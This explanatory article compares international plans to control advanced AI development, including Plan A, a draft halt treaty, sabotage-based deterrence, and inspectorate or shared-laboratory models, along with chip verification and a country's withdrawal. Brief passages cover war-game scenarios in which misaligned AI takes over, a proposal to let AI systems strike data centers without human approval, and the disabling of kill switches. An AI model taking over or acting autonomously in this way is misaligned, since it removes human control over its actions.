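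Davidson also argues that the comparison with nuclear deterrence supports the opposite conclusion. Fear of retaliation keeps Russia from attacking the United States with nuclear weapons, and it might also keep China from attacking American data centers if the United States cheated, because China would lose its own in return. Losing data centers on both sides would not help China catch up either. Both countries would still have older chips in storage, and China's compute would fall from about half of America's to about a tenth. The attack would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, since a country that kept them could quickly rebuild.

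He suggests starting the other way round, by banning new chip factories and data centers while allowing slow progress in software. Governments could add hardware later but would be very reluctant to demolish it. Kokotajlo called this a "very reasonable alternative", but pointed out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Extra chips would also let companies use AI designs that are easier to understand but less efficient.

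Davidson has the stronger argument about enforcement. A threat to destroy most of one's own economy is hard to believe, especially when the danger is uncertain. He also suggests letting AI systems bomb data centers without human approval when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but it would give AI a decision that the plan is meant to reserve for humans.

### A halt well before superintelligence

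The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would stop much sooner. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. They would attract other countries by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and use sanctions where necessary.

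| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10^22 | Free |
| Holding chips equal to more than 16 H100s | Only in monitored facilities |
| Research towards superintelligence, or research that would undermine verification | Prohibited |

People could keep using existing models. The upper limit on training compute is a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much compute as the limit allows.

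The limits on chips and training support each other. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would need about five years to complete a training run of 10^24 operations, so anyone who wanted to break the training limit quickly would have to break the chip limit too.

Better algorithms are harder to contain than chips, because inspectors can count chips but would struggle to detect a new idea. At the low end of the estimates Barnett cites, the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a legal training run in five years could match one 243 times as large today. The draft therefore also restricts research, with the control of nuclear and chemical weapons research as a precedent. The coalition could lower the thresholds as algorithms improved, but that would ban more and more ordinary work.

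Intelligence agencies and police would look for the chips using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers' reports and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to monitored chips to check whether they were running existing models or training new ones, until tamper-resistant devices could do part of that job.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge their agreement's drawbacks. It would mean giving up useful AI abilities and America's technological lead. Inspections could leak secrets, industry and financial markets would suffer, and the new powers would create some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they think the current path creates more. They accept these drawbacks because many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent. They also concede that the political will does not exist and that technical advances could make the agreement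 less effective.

Kokotajlo's main objection is that a full halt would not last, and development would then resume at full speed. A secret project would also eventually overtake the countries that had halted. His team has run about ten role-playing exercises that began with a deal. In roughly two of them, governments restricted computing without opening up research, and learned little about alignment. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. This is weak evidence, because there were only about ten games and supporters of a rival plan organised them, but the players did find the obvious way for a halt to fail.

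Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has the opposite worry, that people working with AI on alignment would probably reach wrong answers and press on anyway. In the same remarks, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he still sees some hope in Plan A because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut development down. Kokotajlo says he might favour a shutdown if he became convinced that deals could stay stable for decades. He and Soares disagree partly about alignment and partly about how long governments would keep to a deal.

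### Deterrence through sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on threats instead of a treaty. Its authors are the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who became Meta's chief AI officer a few months after the paper came out in March 2025. They want to stop any state from using AI to dominate the others. If a state made an aggressive attempt to do so, its rivals would sabotage the project. The authors call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" and consider it close to the situation states already face.

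The threats would escalate in steps. A rival would first spy on a project, then secretly tamper with its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the data center or its power supply with cyberweapons, and finally with missiles. Under the plan, governments would also keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, and make more chips at home.

The strategy assumes that large AI projects are hard to hide and easy to damage, and that a rival can distinguish an attempt at domination from ordinary commercial work. Under the proposal, states would reduce the risk of a mistake by explaining in advance what they would attack, building large data centers far from cities, and allowing inspections that protect company secrets.

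Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that deterrence won't stop the race, because states that regard losing it as certain defeat will accept a high risk of catastrophe and treat the threat as one more risk of competing. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* uses military planning to argue that nobody can judge this kind of deterrence without a model of how much infrastructure an attacker would have to destroy and how long the damage would delay the defender.

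The greatest practical difficulty is deciding when to attack, because AI may advance so gradually that a rival never sees an obvious moment to act. Anthropic says AI already leads about a quarter of its research, and Google DeepMind credits self-improvement for its latest models. If automated research is the danger sign, it has already appeared at American companies, yet no government is known to have attacked a data center to stop them.

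*Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026) points out that nobody has publicly tested a rival plan as a scenario in nearly as much depth as Plan A. Some of Plan A's apparent weaknesses may therefore be visible only because it is so detailed.

### An inspectorate or a shared laboratory

Some proposals copy existing institutions. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would inspect data centers while countries and companies continued to build AI. OpenAI's leaders suggested something like this for superintelligence in May 2023. A laboratory modelled on CERN would build the most advanced AI itself, with money and staff from many countries. The 2023 proposal for a multinational consortium called MAGIC would combine such a laboratory with national bans on advanced AI work elsewhere.

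The IAEA can report a violation but can't punish one. Its board refers serious cases to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. An AI agency with the same rules would be powerless against the two countries that matter most. American diplomats anticipated this problem in 1946. Their Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy would have denied the great powers a veto over punishments, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Guerreschi, who leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, is trying to persuade the people closest to President Trump that he should propose a US–China treaty inspired by the 1946 plan.

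A CERN for AI would avoid part of the inspection problem, since partners would work in the same building. But the country that hosted the laboratory could seize it. CERN has faced little risk of this because a particle accelerator gives its host no military advantage. A laboratory with the world's only superintelligence would also concentrate power, as critics of a single global project warn.

### What inspectors could check

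All of these plans depend on finding chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds that physical inspections could start immediately. Inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Chips could also transmit their location, but that requires secure hardware. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by scientific advisers, notes that one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, which makes new ones easier to track. It warns that reports from developers can't replace outside checks.

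Knowing what the chips are doing is harder. The technical tools for that aren't ready, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026). Without them, governments that agreed to pause training now would probably have to switch off their data centers and use inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed off. Kokotajlo agrees that this would work, since an inspector can feel that a chip is cold, but customers couldn't use the chips. He estimates that the first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. With a crash programme, the verification system could be running in 6 to 18 months.

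Smuggling makes China's chips harder to count. Kokotajlo says a deal depends more on Beijing knowing where those chips are than on Washington knowing, because Beijing has to show them to inspectors. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of China's AI compute was smuggled, which suggests that Beijing might not be able to show inspectors all the chips even if it wanted to comply.

NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China would cheat. It says American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party could exempt anyone it liked. The plans include inspections to catch cheating, so the strength of this objection depends on how much a country could hide from inspectors.

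Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 99 percent of useful AI compute is in large data centers that governments could declare. By Epoch AI's figures, the other 1 percent would still have been about 220,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than the 100,000 or so chips that a frontier training run may need. To use these chips for a secret project, a government would have to gather them from many owners without anyone noticing, then find enough electricity. His team examined a hypothetical Chinese project hidden under a hydroelectric power station and concluded that it could not keep up with the open projects.

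Kokotajlo adds that anyone who believes a small secret cluster could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the largest companies to get there in months. This is a good reply to people who prefer an unrestricted race because a treaty might be broken. It is less reassuring about a full halt, because no open project would be advancing ahead of the secret one.

### A new government wants to leave

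If the United States and China signed one of these plans in 2029, an American president who took office in 2033 could decide in the deal's fifth year to leave it and build superintelligence. American law would probably not stop the president.

| Plan | Response it provides | What others could detect | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Destroy data centers built since the deal | Missing research logs or a forbidden experiment | Almost at once, if monitoring works |
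| Draft halt | Pressure on countries outside the coalition, including sanctions | Inspectors turned away, chips moved or put to new uses | The same day at declared sites |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Sabotage, with no membership to give up | A crash project, through spying | Unpredictable |
| IAEA model | Report to the UN Security Council | Inspectors expelled, or missing equipment | The same day for an expulsion, perhaps a month or more for hidden work |
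| CERN model | Loss of access to the laboratory | Money and staff withdrawn | At once, but work at home could stay hidden |

Kokotajlo has described almost exactly this case. In his version, a new president who is enthusiastic about AI takes office, alignment research has made real progress, and American companies say they have found a safe path. If other governments were frightened enough, they would destroy the new American data centers. If they thought the project would probably go well, they might not dare. The United States would then go ahead despite the threat, and everyone else would hope for the best. He thinks even that would be better than the present race, because the world would have had several more years to study the risks.

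Other governments would have little time to respond. On Davidson's figures, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks at the start of 2033, and about four days by the end of that year if compute kept growing at the same rate. Those governments might see the violation within hours and still be debating it when the project finished. A president who planned the exit in advance could also disable the kill switches and copy the model weights before anyone reacted.

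If the United States turned inspectors away under the draft halt, other countries would know immediately, but the chips would still be in American data centers. With 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed, American developers could pass the treaty's training limit in about seven hours and complete a run 100 times that limit in a month. Sanctions rarely work that fast, and the coalition would have to impose them on one of the two countries that lead it.

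The halt has one important advantage over Plan A if a country leaves the agreement. That country would start from models not much better than today's, so it might still need years to reach superintelligence. Under Plan A, it would start with far more chips and be much closer to superintelligence. But people would probably have learned less about controlling such systems during a halt.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes the plan that an election is least likely to undo, because it doesn't depend on countries staying in an agreement. A new American president would face the same threat of sabotage as the old one. But a change of government could also weaken that threat, since a new Chinese leader who doubted that the American project was dangerous, or feared retaliation, might do nothing.

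One country has already left the nuclear inspection system. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in December 2002 and announced the next month that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. It tested its first bomb in October 2006. The expulsion was known immediately, but nearly four years of diplomacy failed to prevent the test. The IAEA aims to detect any diversion of bomb-ready material within about a month, which would be slow for AI if a project could finish in weeks.

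Spain left CERN in 1969 and rejoined in 1983, with little effect on anyone else. A country leaving a joint AI laboratory would be more serious, because its scientists would return home knowing how the laboratory's systems worked. If they could use that knowledge there, the laboratory's monopoly would last only as long as the separate ban on national projects.

None of these plans could stop the United States or China from breaking its commitments if its government was determined to do so. They could let other countries see that it was leaving, and some could make leaving damaging to the country that left. If a plan kept that country years away from superintelligence, the others would have more chance to use whatever influence they had.

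### What governments and companies have adopted

No government has adopted any of these plans in full. Parts of *Superintelligence Strategy* overlap with American policy, but the United States was already restricting chip exports before the paper appeared. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks on advanced chips, and Nvidia later developed optional software that can estimate which country a chip is in. None of these measures limits what American developers train.

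The European Commission compared its planned computing "gigafactories" to a CERN for AI when it announced funding for them in February 2025. European researchers and companies would share the equipment, but the purpose is to help Europe compete, and the plan doesn't require anyone elsewhere to stop building AI.

Boaz Barak of OpenAI praised Plan A's emphasis on transparency and wide access, according to Mowshowitz. But no frontier developer publishes live logs of its research, and Kokotajlo thinks total transparency is probably the part of his plan least likely to happen.

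Plan A starts with a deal between Washington and Beijing, but he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it. One rule he suggests would require frontier developers to use at least 80 percent of their computing to serve customers, leaving no more than 20 percent for research and training, compared with perhaps half today. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent. Like the speed limit in Amodei's proposed law, the rule would need approval from Congress but not from China.
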